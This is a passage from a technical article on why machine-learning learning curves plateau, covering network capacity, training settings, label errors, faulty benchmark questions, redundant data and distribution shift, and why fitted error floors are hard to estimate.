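One of their examples uses an infinitely wide network with a single hidden layer. Its inputs are points on a circle, each given by an angle θ between −π and π, and the target is θ². Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of the point's two coordinates and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In one version, each neuron first adds a constant to z, called a bias term, which is unrelated to the statistical bias in the error decomposition. The error falls as n^(−3/4) with bias terms but converges to a positive constant without them.

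The reason is visible if one compares opposite points on the circle:

1. A neuron's output equals z/2 + |z|/2. Moving to the opposite point reverses the sign of z but leaves |z| unchanged.
2. The difference between the network's outputs at opposite points is therefore a sum of terms proportional to z. Around the circle, any such sum traces a single smooth wave.
3. For the target θ², the difference between opposite points is 2πθ − π² for θ between 0 and π. This is a straight line, which becomes a zigzag around the whole circle, and no single smooth wave matches a zigzag.

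The part of θ² that the network cannot represent has a mean square of 0.117, about 1.4% of the target's variance. The network's learning curve would look like an ordinary power law until the error approached 0.117. After that, more data or more neurons would not lower the error much, but adding one constant to each neuron would.

Other design choices determine which functions a network cannot learn. The same network without bias terms can learn a sawtooth wave that repeats every half-turn, and its error falls as n^(−1/4). If each neuron squares its output, the error converges to a constant instead.

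These results assume fixed features. A network that learns its features can adapt them to the target, so the theorem doesn't establish how often practical networks have this kind of limit. It does show that a plateau can come from the network even if the plateau doesn't change as the network gets wider.

### Training settings that no longer suit the data

Even when a network has enough capacity, its test error can stop falling with more data because training fails to find good weights. The Baidu language models departed from their power-law trend for this reason, until retuning the batch size and learning rate brought the word models back to the trend or just above it. A researcher who had kept the original settings might have concluded from the bend in the curve that more text no longer helped.

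In other Baidu experiments, the errors of the Deep Speech 2 networks also drifted above the trend on the largest training sets, while those of a competing speech design that was easier to train tended to stay closer to it. The errors of the best translation networks began to move away from the trend at the largest sizes too. Hestness and colleagues expected that a more thorough search for settings would have brought them back.

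A model with a single weight w shows how fixed settings can create a floor. Suppose the loss above its minimum is w²/2, so the best value of w is 0, and training starts at w = 1. Each step uses one new example to estimate the slope of the loss, with random noise of variance 1, and subtracts the learning rate times this estimate from w. The weight approaches 0, but with a constant learning rate the noise keeps it from ever settling there.

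| Examples n | Expected loss, learning rate 0.1 | Expected loss, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.409 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.185 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.069 |
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |

The higher learning rate is better up to 100 examples, but its curve is flat from about 50 onwards. A researcher who tuned the learning rate on 50 examples and kept it would find that ten times as much data brought no improvement. The error on this plateau is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a larger batch or a lower learning rate reduces it. This is why most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. The Baidu group usually raised both the learning rate and the batch size, so the toy model explains at most part of what they saw.

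Studies of language models disagree about which settings have to change as n grows. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly as n^(−0.25), so a hundred times as much text would lower it by a factor of about 3.2. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and much less on the size of the model.

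*Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) disputes both patterns. In its experiments, the best learning rate was almost constant, changing by at most about 30% for a hundredfold increase in data. The paper attributes the proposed rule for batch sizes to a narrow range of fitted data. But the best weight decay fell as n grew, so even these results give a reason to tune again at each size.

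Part of the difficulty is that n combines the number of training steps with the number of examples in each step. Doubling the data by doubling the batch size reduces the noise in each step but gives the network no additional steps. If the number of steps limits the loss, the curve will look flat. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore replaces the single data term in the usual scaling law with separate terms for steps and batch size. The new law, fitted to a large set of training runs, correctly recovered how the best batch size changes with scale.

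### Models that have already trained for a long time

Developers often continue training an existing language model on new text, or enlarge it and train it further, because training a new one from scratch costs more. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that this can flatten the learning curve for the new data. In more than 450 runs, they trained models on n₁ tokens of web text, then on n tokens in a second stage, and varied both numbers. For the second stage they either switched to computer code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued with web text.

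The test loss after the second stage followed

loss = c + A·n₁^(−a)·n^(−(b − g·log n₁))

where c is the floor and A, a, b and g are positive constants. The factor n₁^(−a) means that a longer first stage gives the second stage a better start. But the exponent for new data, b − g·log n₁, shrinks each time the first stage gets longer.

If the exponent is 0.30 after a first stage of a billion tokens and falls by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in those tokens, it would be 0.15 after a trillion. Doubling the new data would then remove about 10% of the loss above the floor, compared with 19% for the model first trained on a billion tokens.

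The interaction between the two stages was clearest when Liew and Kato doubled a model's size by copying its layers. The formula's error in predicting runs left out of the fit was 0.0028 with the interaction and 0.0078 without it. With the interaction, the formula predicts that the curves converge as the amount of new data grows, so the head start from a long first stage gradually disappears, whereas the simpler formula predicts that they stay nearly parallel.

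Liew and Kato suggest that a long first stage leaves the weights so specialised that the model explores new solutions slowly. They also tested two other possible causes. The interaction remained when they restarted from a copy of the model saved before its learning rate had dropped, and also when they drew 25% of the second-stage text from the first-stage data.

The remedy is to start from a model with less training or to train a new one from scratch, and the fitted law can help developers choose between these options. The law can't hold for arbitrarily long first stages, because its exponent would eventually reach zero and then turn negative. Liew and Kato discuss its limits for extremely large token counts.

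### Random starting weights

Networks trained from different starting weights make different predictions, and this disagreement can also keep the average error high. This initialisation variance adds directly to each network's expected squared error, and more data removes little of it, as expected from the earlier formula for the scatter between runs.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured when this disagreement begins to dominate. They trained networks to learn a polynomial that depended on a single direction in a ten-dimensional input, with no noise in the labels. They varied n from 30 to 10,000 examples and the width from 30 to about 2,150 neurons per layer. For each combination of settings, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 sets of starting weights.

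They compared these networks with an infinitely wide one, whose predictions do not depend on the random starting weights. The infinitely wide network's error fell as n^(−2) on this task. The finite networks' curves eventually flattened, leaving them with higher error. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks trained on the same examples removed much of the difference, and most of the variance came from the starting weights rather than from the choice of examples.

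A trained network in these experiments had almost the same error as a kernel method that used the network's final kernel. In a network of width w, the kernel differs from that of an infinitely wide network by a random amount with a variance proportional to 1/w. This randomness makes the predictions vary and adds an error term proportional to 1/w. This term depends on the width, so more training examples do not remove it.

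In an idealised version with both constants set to one, the error is n^(−2) + 1/w, where n is the number of training examples and w is the network's width. The two terms are equal at n = √w, so the learning curve of a network with a width of 10,000 starts to flatten near n = 100. Averaging 20 networks divides the second term by 20, and the terms are then equal at about 450 examples. The table gives errors in millionths.

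| Examples n | Infinitely wide network | One network of width 10,000 | Average of 20 such networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,005 |
| 30 | 1,111 | 1,211 | 1,116 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 105 |
| 300 | 11 | 111 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 | 6 |

A single network 20 times as wide would also have a second term 20 times smaller. But the number of weights in a network with several hidden layers grows roughly with the square of its width, so the wider network would have about 400 times as many weights as the original, while the 20 separate networks together have 20 times as many.

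The measured transition, defined as the point where initialisation variance makes up half of the error, grew roughly as the square root of the network's width w. Atanasov and colleagues stress that this rule depends on the task. If the error of the infinitely wide network falls as n^(−β), the transition is at n = w^(1/β). With w = 10,000, that is 10,000 examples for β = 1 and 100 million for β = 0.5. When the error falls slowly, this kind of plateau therefore appears much later, if at all.

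Feature learning also delays the plateau. Atanasov and colleagues controlled feature learning by changing the scale of the network's output. When the scale is large, tiny weight changes can fit the examples, so the features stay close to their random starting values. When it is small, the weights must change much more, and the features adapt to the task. This makes the kernel give more weight to the patterns that matter for the answer and depend less on the starting weights. Networks with strong feature learning became limited by variance at larger n and levelled off at a lower error. Over some range of n they did better than the infinitely wide network, but they too fell behind it at large enough n.

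In one experiment with networks of width 100, averaging the final kernels and then fitting the examples with the averaged kernel gave a lower error than averaging the networks' predictions. The advantage was large when the features barely changed during training and negligible when feature learning was strong.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained image networks, wide ResNets with a width setting of 64, to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. They used between 512 and 32,768 training images and averaged groups of 20 networks. Several of the effects carried over:

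- Networks with strong feature learning had lower error at every training-set size, and averages of such networks had the lowest error of all.
- With enough images, networks with weak feature learning gained more from averaging, and those with the weakest became limited by variance at smaller n.

But in the networks with strong feature learning, which are closer to those that engineers use, variance eventually began to fall as n grew, unlike the constant term in the idealised formula. The image experiments also used only one width, so they don't show how the start of the plateau depends on width.

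The exponent may also matter for the image networks. With a width of 64 and both constants set to one, the crossing point is about 4,100 images for β = 0.5 but about a million for β = 0.3, far more than the largest training set in the experiment. Because the real constants are unknown, initialisation variance is a less certain cause of plateaus for image classifiers in ordinary use than in the polynomial task, where it is well supported.

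## Which plateaus come from the data?

Even a large, well-tuned network can plateau because of its data. The inputs may not fully determine the answer, or some labels may be wrong. New examples may mostly repeat old ones or come from conditions unlike those in the test set.

### Inputs that leave the answer open

Suppose a network has to tell illness A from illness B using only a patient's age and main symptom. Among patients with a particular age and symptom, 70% have A and 30% have B. Answering A for all of them is wrong 30% of the time, and no predictor can have a lower error rate on these patients because their inputs are identical.

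More examples help only until the predictor reliably picks A, the more common diagnosis. A predictor that copies the diagnosis of one earlier patient with the same age and symptom is wrong 42% of the time. Using the majority diagnosis of 5 such patients lowers the error to 36.5%, and using 25 lowers it to 30.7%. More patients cannot lower it below 30%. The lowest possible test loss is 0.61, which a predictor reaches by giving A a probability of 70%.

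Adding an input can lower the irreducible error. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have A and 30 have B, so always answering A is wrong for 30%. A blood test is positive for 90% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. Answering A after a positive test and B after a negative one is wrong for the 7 patients with A who test negative and the 6 with B who test positive, so the irreducible error drops to 13%.

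The new input lowers the error only if it is informative enough to change some answers. If the test were positive for 60% of patients with A and 40% of patients with B, A would still be the likelier illness after a negative result (28 patients against 18). The error would stay at 30%, although the loss would fall slightly.

The same applies to other kinds of data. Cagnetta and colleagues' measurements imply that language models have a lower floor when they see more of the preceding text. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, notes that for some tasks better sensing can help more than additional demonstrations.

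A photograph can also fit more than one label. ImageNet, a common test for vision models, has photographs from 1,000 categories, with one label per image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that a third of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show objects from more than one category. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a phone and a T-shirt. The label typically depends on the search query that retrieved the photograph, and a classifier cannot see that query.

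### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a fraction ρ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, and the network's true error is e. The test counts a mistake when the network is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − ρ). It also counts one when the network is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)ρ. If both are wrong they agree, and the test counts a correct answer. Adding the two probabilities gives

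measured error = ρ + e·(1 − 2ρ)

With ρ = 3% and e = 2%, the measured error is 4.9%. A perfect network would still score 3%.

| True error | Measured error with 3% wrong labels | Share of counted mistakes that come from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 37% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 86% |

If the true error follows a power law with exponent β = 0.3 and no floor, halving it from 2% to 1% takes ten times the data. If wrong test labels add about 3 percentage points to the measured error, the measured error falls only from about 5% to 4% over the same increase in data.

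With many classes, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong test label, so the measured error is close to ρ + e(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of test labels that are wrong and e is the model's error rate against the correct labels. When both are small, this is approximately ρ + e.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong in ten well-known test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets with many flags, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets,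 and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and about 5.8% for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

These are lower limits, because the workers saw only examples that the algorithm had flagged. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all of ImageNet's validation images, using suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

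However, annotators can disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with an older relabelling of the same images. Leaving out unclear cases, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to the older relabelling and 11.1% according to the new one. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

Guo also looked at the 1,892 images that 66 ImageNet classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and 26% had a correct label but showed several objects from ImageNet's class list. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object from the list. Most of these shared errors are therefore not evidence that the visual task is too hard for the classifiers.

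The formula for measured error assumes that the network's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. In practice they are often related, because the training and test labels come from the same process. If annotators regularly confuse two species of snake, a network trained on their labels can learn the same confusion, and its wrong answers will count as correct wherever the test labels contain the same mistake. In the extreme case, a network that reproduces every test label, including the wrong ones, has a measured error of 0% and a true error of ρ.

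Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this. On mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. A larger network can therefore get a measured error below ρ by learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, so its learning curve can keep falling without a matching gain in true accuracy.

### Questions that no model can get right

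Language-model benchmarks have the same problem when some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, estimated the highest reachable accuracy from the shape of the scores. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights on up to 350 billion tokens and fitted

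−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α + E

where C is the amount of computation used in training. As C grows, the first term on the right vanishes and accuracy approaches e^(−E). The network and the training text grew together in these runs, so this is not a learning curve for a fixed network.

The estimated maximum was 0.903 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning; 0.912 for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and 0.947 for LAMBADA, where it predicts the last word of a passage. For seven other benchmarks, it was 1.0. The estimates for the remaining two were 0.776 and 0.51, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct because the models were still far from a perfect score. They recommend comparing a fitted maximum with the number of faulty questions, since the fit alone doesn't show what causes the ceiling.

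Direct checks have found similar shares of faulty questions in some other tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. It also cites a limit of about 96% on scores in an Arabic counterpart, due to wrong answer keys. Faulty questions can also hide models' real mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, and leading models still got some elementary-school word problems wrong.

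Faulty questions and grading matter more in hard benchmarks, where a low score is easy to mistake for a limit of the models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. In three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 cases they reviewed came from faults in the question or the grading, and four were the model's mistakes. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6·P/18.

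After corrections, the model's score on the physics questions of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This rise overstates the effect of the faults, because the two scores cover different questions, 202 in the original set and 116 in the corrected one. The physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed, so the corrections removed faulty questions that lowered the score but left in any that the model happened to answer "correctly". The original score was still far too low as a measure of the model's physics ability.

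A benchmark's ceiling can also make progress from one model to the next look slower. In six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that required a function name missing from the problem description.

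That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best score so far. The true limit is less clear because some models' training data included solutions. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Replacing an old benchmark does not always remove its errors, because developers often build new benchmarks from older ones and copy the labels (Land, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Filtering for difficulty can make this worse. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong classifier got wrong, and according to new annotations, 32% of those that came from ImageNet have no correct label.

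### Wrong labels in the training set

Wrong training labels have a different effect, because a network can average over many examples. Suppose each label in a two-class problem is flipped at random with probability η. If a fraction q of the true labels at some input is "yes", a fraction (1 − 2η)q + η of the recorded labels is "yes". With η = 0.2, a true share of 90% becomes 74%, and a true share of 60% becomes 56%. The more common label stays the same as long as η is below one half, so a network with enough examples can still learn it.

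The network needs more examples when labels are noisy. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random between two answers, the right answer's lead is multiplied by 1 − 2η, while the random scatter in each answer's share of the labels stays about the same for close calls. Since this scatter falls as 1/√n with n examples, the network needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times for η = 0.2 and 25 times for η = 0.4.

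The same noise does leave a floor in the test loss. At an input where the true probability of "yes" is 90%, a network trained on the noisy labels learns to predict 74%. Its loss on correct labels is 0.41 instead of 0.33, and more data with the same noise will not lower it.

Random flips can also leave a floor in the error if the network follows individual labels too closely. A predictor that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong about 20% of the time when η = 0.2, even if the labels would otherwise be certain. More data bring the nearest example closer, but its label is just as likely to be flipped. Taking the majority of the five nearest examples lowers the error to 5.8%, and the majority of 25 lowers it to 0.04%. A deep network that fits every noisy label may partly behave like the copying predictor, which is one reason to use early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

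Systematic labeling mistakes create a minimum test error that averaging over more examples cannot remove. If annotators give most sidewinders the name of a similar-looking viper, extra examples only make the network predict the wrong name more confidently. Correcting the labels, or adding an input such as where the photograph was taken, would lower this minimum.

### A plateau in training on automatic labels

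Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a training set with both noisy labels and repetitive data. Multimodal process reward models judge each step of a worked solution to a problem that includes images. The training set had 565,096 worked solutions with 3.17 million steps.

To label each step automatically, a model generated 16 ways of finishing the solution from that step, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right final answer. This rule is lenient, because even if only 5% of continuations from a bad step succeed by luck, the step has a 56% chance of being labelled correct.

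The researchers fine-tuned two models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for one pass each on random subsets of this data, and tested them on steps that people had labelled. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of steps of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a step as that kind.

| Share of training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
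|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.6 |

A random quarter of the data gave 86% of the full improvement for the first model and 93% for the second. Li and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the excess loss. One term of the bound falls as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, and the other as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. Noisy labels make the second term larger, so Li and colleagues conclude that noise in the weight updates limited the models more than a shortage of examples did.

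The experiment only partly supports this explanation. If the number of steps were the main limit, four passes over the random quarter should have almost matched one pass over the full dataset. A moderate gap remained, and the model trained on the random quarter got slightly worse towards the end, which is a sign of overfitting.

The choice of examples gave clearer evidence. The researchers ranked the solutions by

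(p·(1 − p) + 0.05)·R

where p is the share of steps labelled correct, and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. A solution with 3 of 5 steps labelled correct and R = 0.8 scores 0.23. A solution with only correct steps and R = 1 scores 0.05, because it contains no mistakes to learn from. With the best 10% of solutions by this ranking, InternVL2.5-8B scored 65.5, slightly above its result with all the data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed the best 25% to do the same.

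The first model's score on the full data fell from 65.1 to 63.0 when a step was labelled correct only if at least three of the 16 continuations succeeded, probably because this stricter rule marked difficult but correct steps as wrong. Small differences in these scores mean little, however, since the first model did slightly better with a random 5% of the data than with a random 10%.

### Repeated examples and pruning

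If examples repeat, a training set of size n holds less information than n distinct examples would. When every example appears twice, the learning curve shifts right by a factor of two. But if the share of repeats grows with the dataset, a plateau appears.

Suppose a company collects photographs from a pool of 100,000 distinct scenes, drawing scenes at random. After 100,000 photographs it has covered about 63,000 scenes, after 400,000 about 98,200, and after 800,000 nearly all of them. If the error above the floor falls as the number of distinct scenes to the power −0.3, going from 400,000 to 800,000 photographs lowers that error by about 0.5%. Doubling the number of distinct scenes would have lowered it by 19%.

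Examples can be redundant even if they are not near-copies. Suppose a learner must find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". With 1,000 random examples, the nearest ones on either side of this point are about 0.002 apart, and the other 998 add no information about where it is. Halving this gap takes about 1,000 more random examples, but only one if the learner can ask for an example in its middle.

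Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether removing redundant examples, called pruning, could beat the power law. They calculated the result for a simple linear classifier. A model trained briefly on all the data ranked the examples by how close they were to its boundary between the two classes, and the final model trained only on the closest ones. Three results followed:

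- If the ranking is perfect and the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. With any fixed fraction, it eventually returns to a power law with β = 1.
- Keeping the hardest examples works best when data are plentiful. When they are scarce, the easiest are better, because the model still has to learn the basics.
- An imperfect ranking limits how much can go. If the ranking model's boundary is off by an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool gives no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

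Experiments with deep networks agreed in part. On several image datasets, error fell faster than a power law as the researchers pruned larger pools more heavily. A vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match fine-tuning on all of it. The savings were much smaller on ImageNet. Training on about 80% of the images came close to training on all of them, but only with the best of the ten ranking methods tested.

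*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data is kept, and therefore can't beat the power law. Performance dropped sharply in that range and did not improve much with a larger pool of examples. This is compatible with the limits that Sorscher and colleagues calculated for imperfect rankings, but it makes finding a good enough ranking for large, varied datasets seem less likely.

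Choosing examples by difficulty is also risky when labels are noisy. Guo's results suggest that the hardest images include many mislabelled ones, so keeping only hard examples may raise the proportion of wrong labels. Pruning saves computation, but someone still has to collect the whole pool first, so a plateau in the error as the pool grows does not go away.

### Training in one setting and testing in another

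Test error, as defined earlier, is measured on examples from the same source as the training data. Engineers often need a network to work on data from other sources, and the learning curve for those sources can flatten while the curve for the original source keeps falling.

One measured case comes from robot imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy movements that people have demonstrated. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a group based at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. In one task the robot poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster, and in another it placed a computer mouse on a pad. The group tested every network in rooms or with objects that were not in its training data, and people scored each trial from 0 to 1.

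Scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair of a room and an object, which was about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. As the number of pairs grew, the gap to a perfect score kept falling, roughly as a power of that number. New rooms also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain did not come from having more data.

*HubEgo-100K* (2026), a report on video data for robots, quotes further figures from the pouring experiment. With one object per room, the score rose from 0.14 with one training room to 0.74 with 16. With four objects in each of the 16 rooms, the score was 0.73.

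The earlier formula for repeated runs that share something also explains this pattern. Here ρ is the correlation between two demonstrations from the same room, and k demonstrations from one room are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. The table assumes ρ = 0.1.

| Rooms | Demonstrations per room | Total n | Worth in independent demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
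| 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 271 |
| 32 | 120 | 3,840 | 298 |
| 64 | 50 | 3,200 | 542 |

More than doubling the demonstrations in the same rooms adds 10% to the useful amount, while doubling the number of rooms doubles it.

The Tsinghua group used its results to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings in one afternoon, and the trained robots succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places. The group also predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, but did not test this. The prediction came from a curve that was fitted to only six points and had no error floor, so the true number could be much higher.

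Another robot study, *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), shows why the test conditions matter. It tested three methods on five simulated tasks. Success often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and sometimes it fell. The paper suggests that a few demonstrations were already enough for these narrow tasks.

*WorldToken* (2026) used simulated demonstrations that a program made by altering a fixed set of human ones. As the number of demonstrations grew from 50 to 2,900, the error in predicting held-out movements fell as a power law, and it fell more steeply for larger networks. But larger networks did not improve to a matching degree at completing the tasks. The paper suggests that the altered demonstrations may reinforce similar behaviour, so that a larger network imitates the movements more exactly without becoming much better at the tasks.

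## How can a real plateau be told from an apparent one?

Wrong labels, repetitive data, small networks and poor training settings can all flatten a learning curve. But a curve can also look flat while the error is still falling, because of how it is plotted or because the measurements cover too short a range. A researcher has to check that the error has stopped falling before looking for a cause.

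### Why looking is not enough

A power law with no floor appears to flatten when plotted on linear axes. Suppose the error is n^(−0.3) and the horizontal axis runs from one example to a million. The error drops from 1 to 0.032 over the first tenth of the axis and only from 0.032 to 0.016 over the rest, so the curve appears to bend early and then level off. If the axis runs to 10 million instead, the bend appears at about ten times as many examples, because a power law has the same shape at every scale, and a bend that moves in this way is an effect of the plot.

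Log-log axes remove this illusion, but they don't help much if the measurements cover a short range. The table compares a curve that falls to zero with one that has a floor of 0.5.

| n | n^(−0.1) | 0.5 + 0.5·n^(−0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.673 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.602 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.521 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.5 |

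The two curves agree within 1% from n = 1 to n = 10. If n counts thousands of images, 1% noise would hide the difference between them in an experiment with 1,000 to 10,000 images. At a million images (n = 1,000), their errors are 0.50 and 0.60.

The opposite mistake is to declare a plateau because the last doubling of the data brought no statistically significant gain. Suppose the error has been falling as n^(−0.3) and is now 8%, so the trend predicts a drop of 1.5 points at the next doubling. Four runs at each size, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, show a drop of 0.3. The standard error of this drop is 0.32, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 0.9. That range excludes 1.5, so progress has slowed. But it includes 0.56, the drop expected if the error were approaching a floor of 5% with the same exponent, so the experiment doesn't show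 that progress has ended.

### Why fitted floors are unreliable

Fitting c + a·n^(−β) gives a number for the floor c, but small measurement errors can change that number a great deal. Suppose a network's test error is E₁, E₂ and E₃ at three training-set sizes, each twice the one before. The error above the floor shrinks by the same factor at each doubling, so (E₂ − c)² = (E₁ − c)·(E₃ − c). Solving for c gives

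c = (E₁·E₃ − E₂²)/(E₁ + E₃ − 2·E₂)

With errors of 20%, 17% and 14.6%, the floor is 5%. The table shows how the floor changes if the middle measurement is off by 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation Jordan found between runs on CIFAR-10.

| Middle error | Fitted floor c | Fitted exponent β | Predicted error after another doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9% | 8.0% | 0.43 | 12.9% |
| 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.32 | 12.7% |
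| 17.1% | −1.0% | 0.21 | 12.4% |

The fitted floor ranges from 8% to an impossible negative value, while the prediction for the next doubling changes by only half a point.

Hoiem and colleagues found the same pattern in their refits. The fitted floor varied widely, but the error and steepness at the largest training-set size were stable.

They therefore recommend reporting those two numbers instead of the floor. Their measure of steepness, called data-reliance, is R = 2·β·a·n^(−β). Quadrupling the data lowers the error by about R/2, and cutting it to a quarter raises the error by about R. In the three fits above, R is between 5.7 and 6.7 points.

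Leaving the floor out of the fit doesn't solve the problem. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models against the number of weights, with the amount of training text held fixed. Without a floor, the exponent was nearly halved and the mean squared error of the fit was almost ten times as large. An extra adjustable parameter always improves a fit to six points, but an improvement this large suggests that the curve really does bend.

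The estimated floor also depends on the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) modelled the loss of a language model with N weights trained on n tokens as

loss = c + (A/N^α + B/n^β)^k

With k = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for model size and data. Fitting the law to a published grid of about 300 training runs gave a floor of 0.45. When k was also fitted, its value was 0.41 and the floor fell to 0.03. On the study's own grid, the floor was 1.75 with k = 1 and 1.14 with k fitted.

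Both versions of the formula fitted the published grid well, with average errors of 0.77% and 0.41% on held-out runs inside the grid. Repeating either fit on different subsets of the runs changed the estimated floor by only about 0.01 or 0.02. An error bar calculated from one version would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty in the floor.

The two versions give different floors because k changes how fast the data term falls. For a very large model, the exponent for data is k·β, or about 0.16 here, compared with 0.24 in the Chinchilla fit. A term that falls more slowly can match the same measurements with a lower floor, as in the example of n^(−0.1). Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is almost zero. None of the runs reached the scale where the loss levels off, so the measurements don't determine how much of the total loss is floor.

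A better check is to fit each formula without the largest runs and see which one predicts them. On the grid Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the average error on runs well beyond the fitted range was 5.17% for the Chinchilla law and 0.70% for the new law. On the published grid, the errors were 2.46% and 2.31%, so even these larger runs barely helped determine whether the floor was 0.45 or 0.03.

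Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, fitted a floor to simulated curves whose true floor was zero. The simulations copied the typical design of 117 published curves, which relate error to resources such as the number of weights, computation, energy or response time, so the result concerns resource curves in general and not only training-set size. Depending on the shape of the simulated curve, the fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error. The median for the published curves was 96%, which a simulated curve with no floor could also produce.

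Ignatov compares the floor to the share of patients that a treatment cures. A study that follows patients for five years cannot distinguish those who are cured from those who will relapse in year eight. Similarly, measurements that stop at some n cannot distinguish error that will never disappear from error that disappears slowly.

The fitting procedure also adds uncertainty. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues refitted three collections of language-model runs, changing one decision at a time. The choice of formula, the models' learning rate and the method of minimising the fitting error all affected the resulting law.

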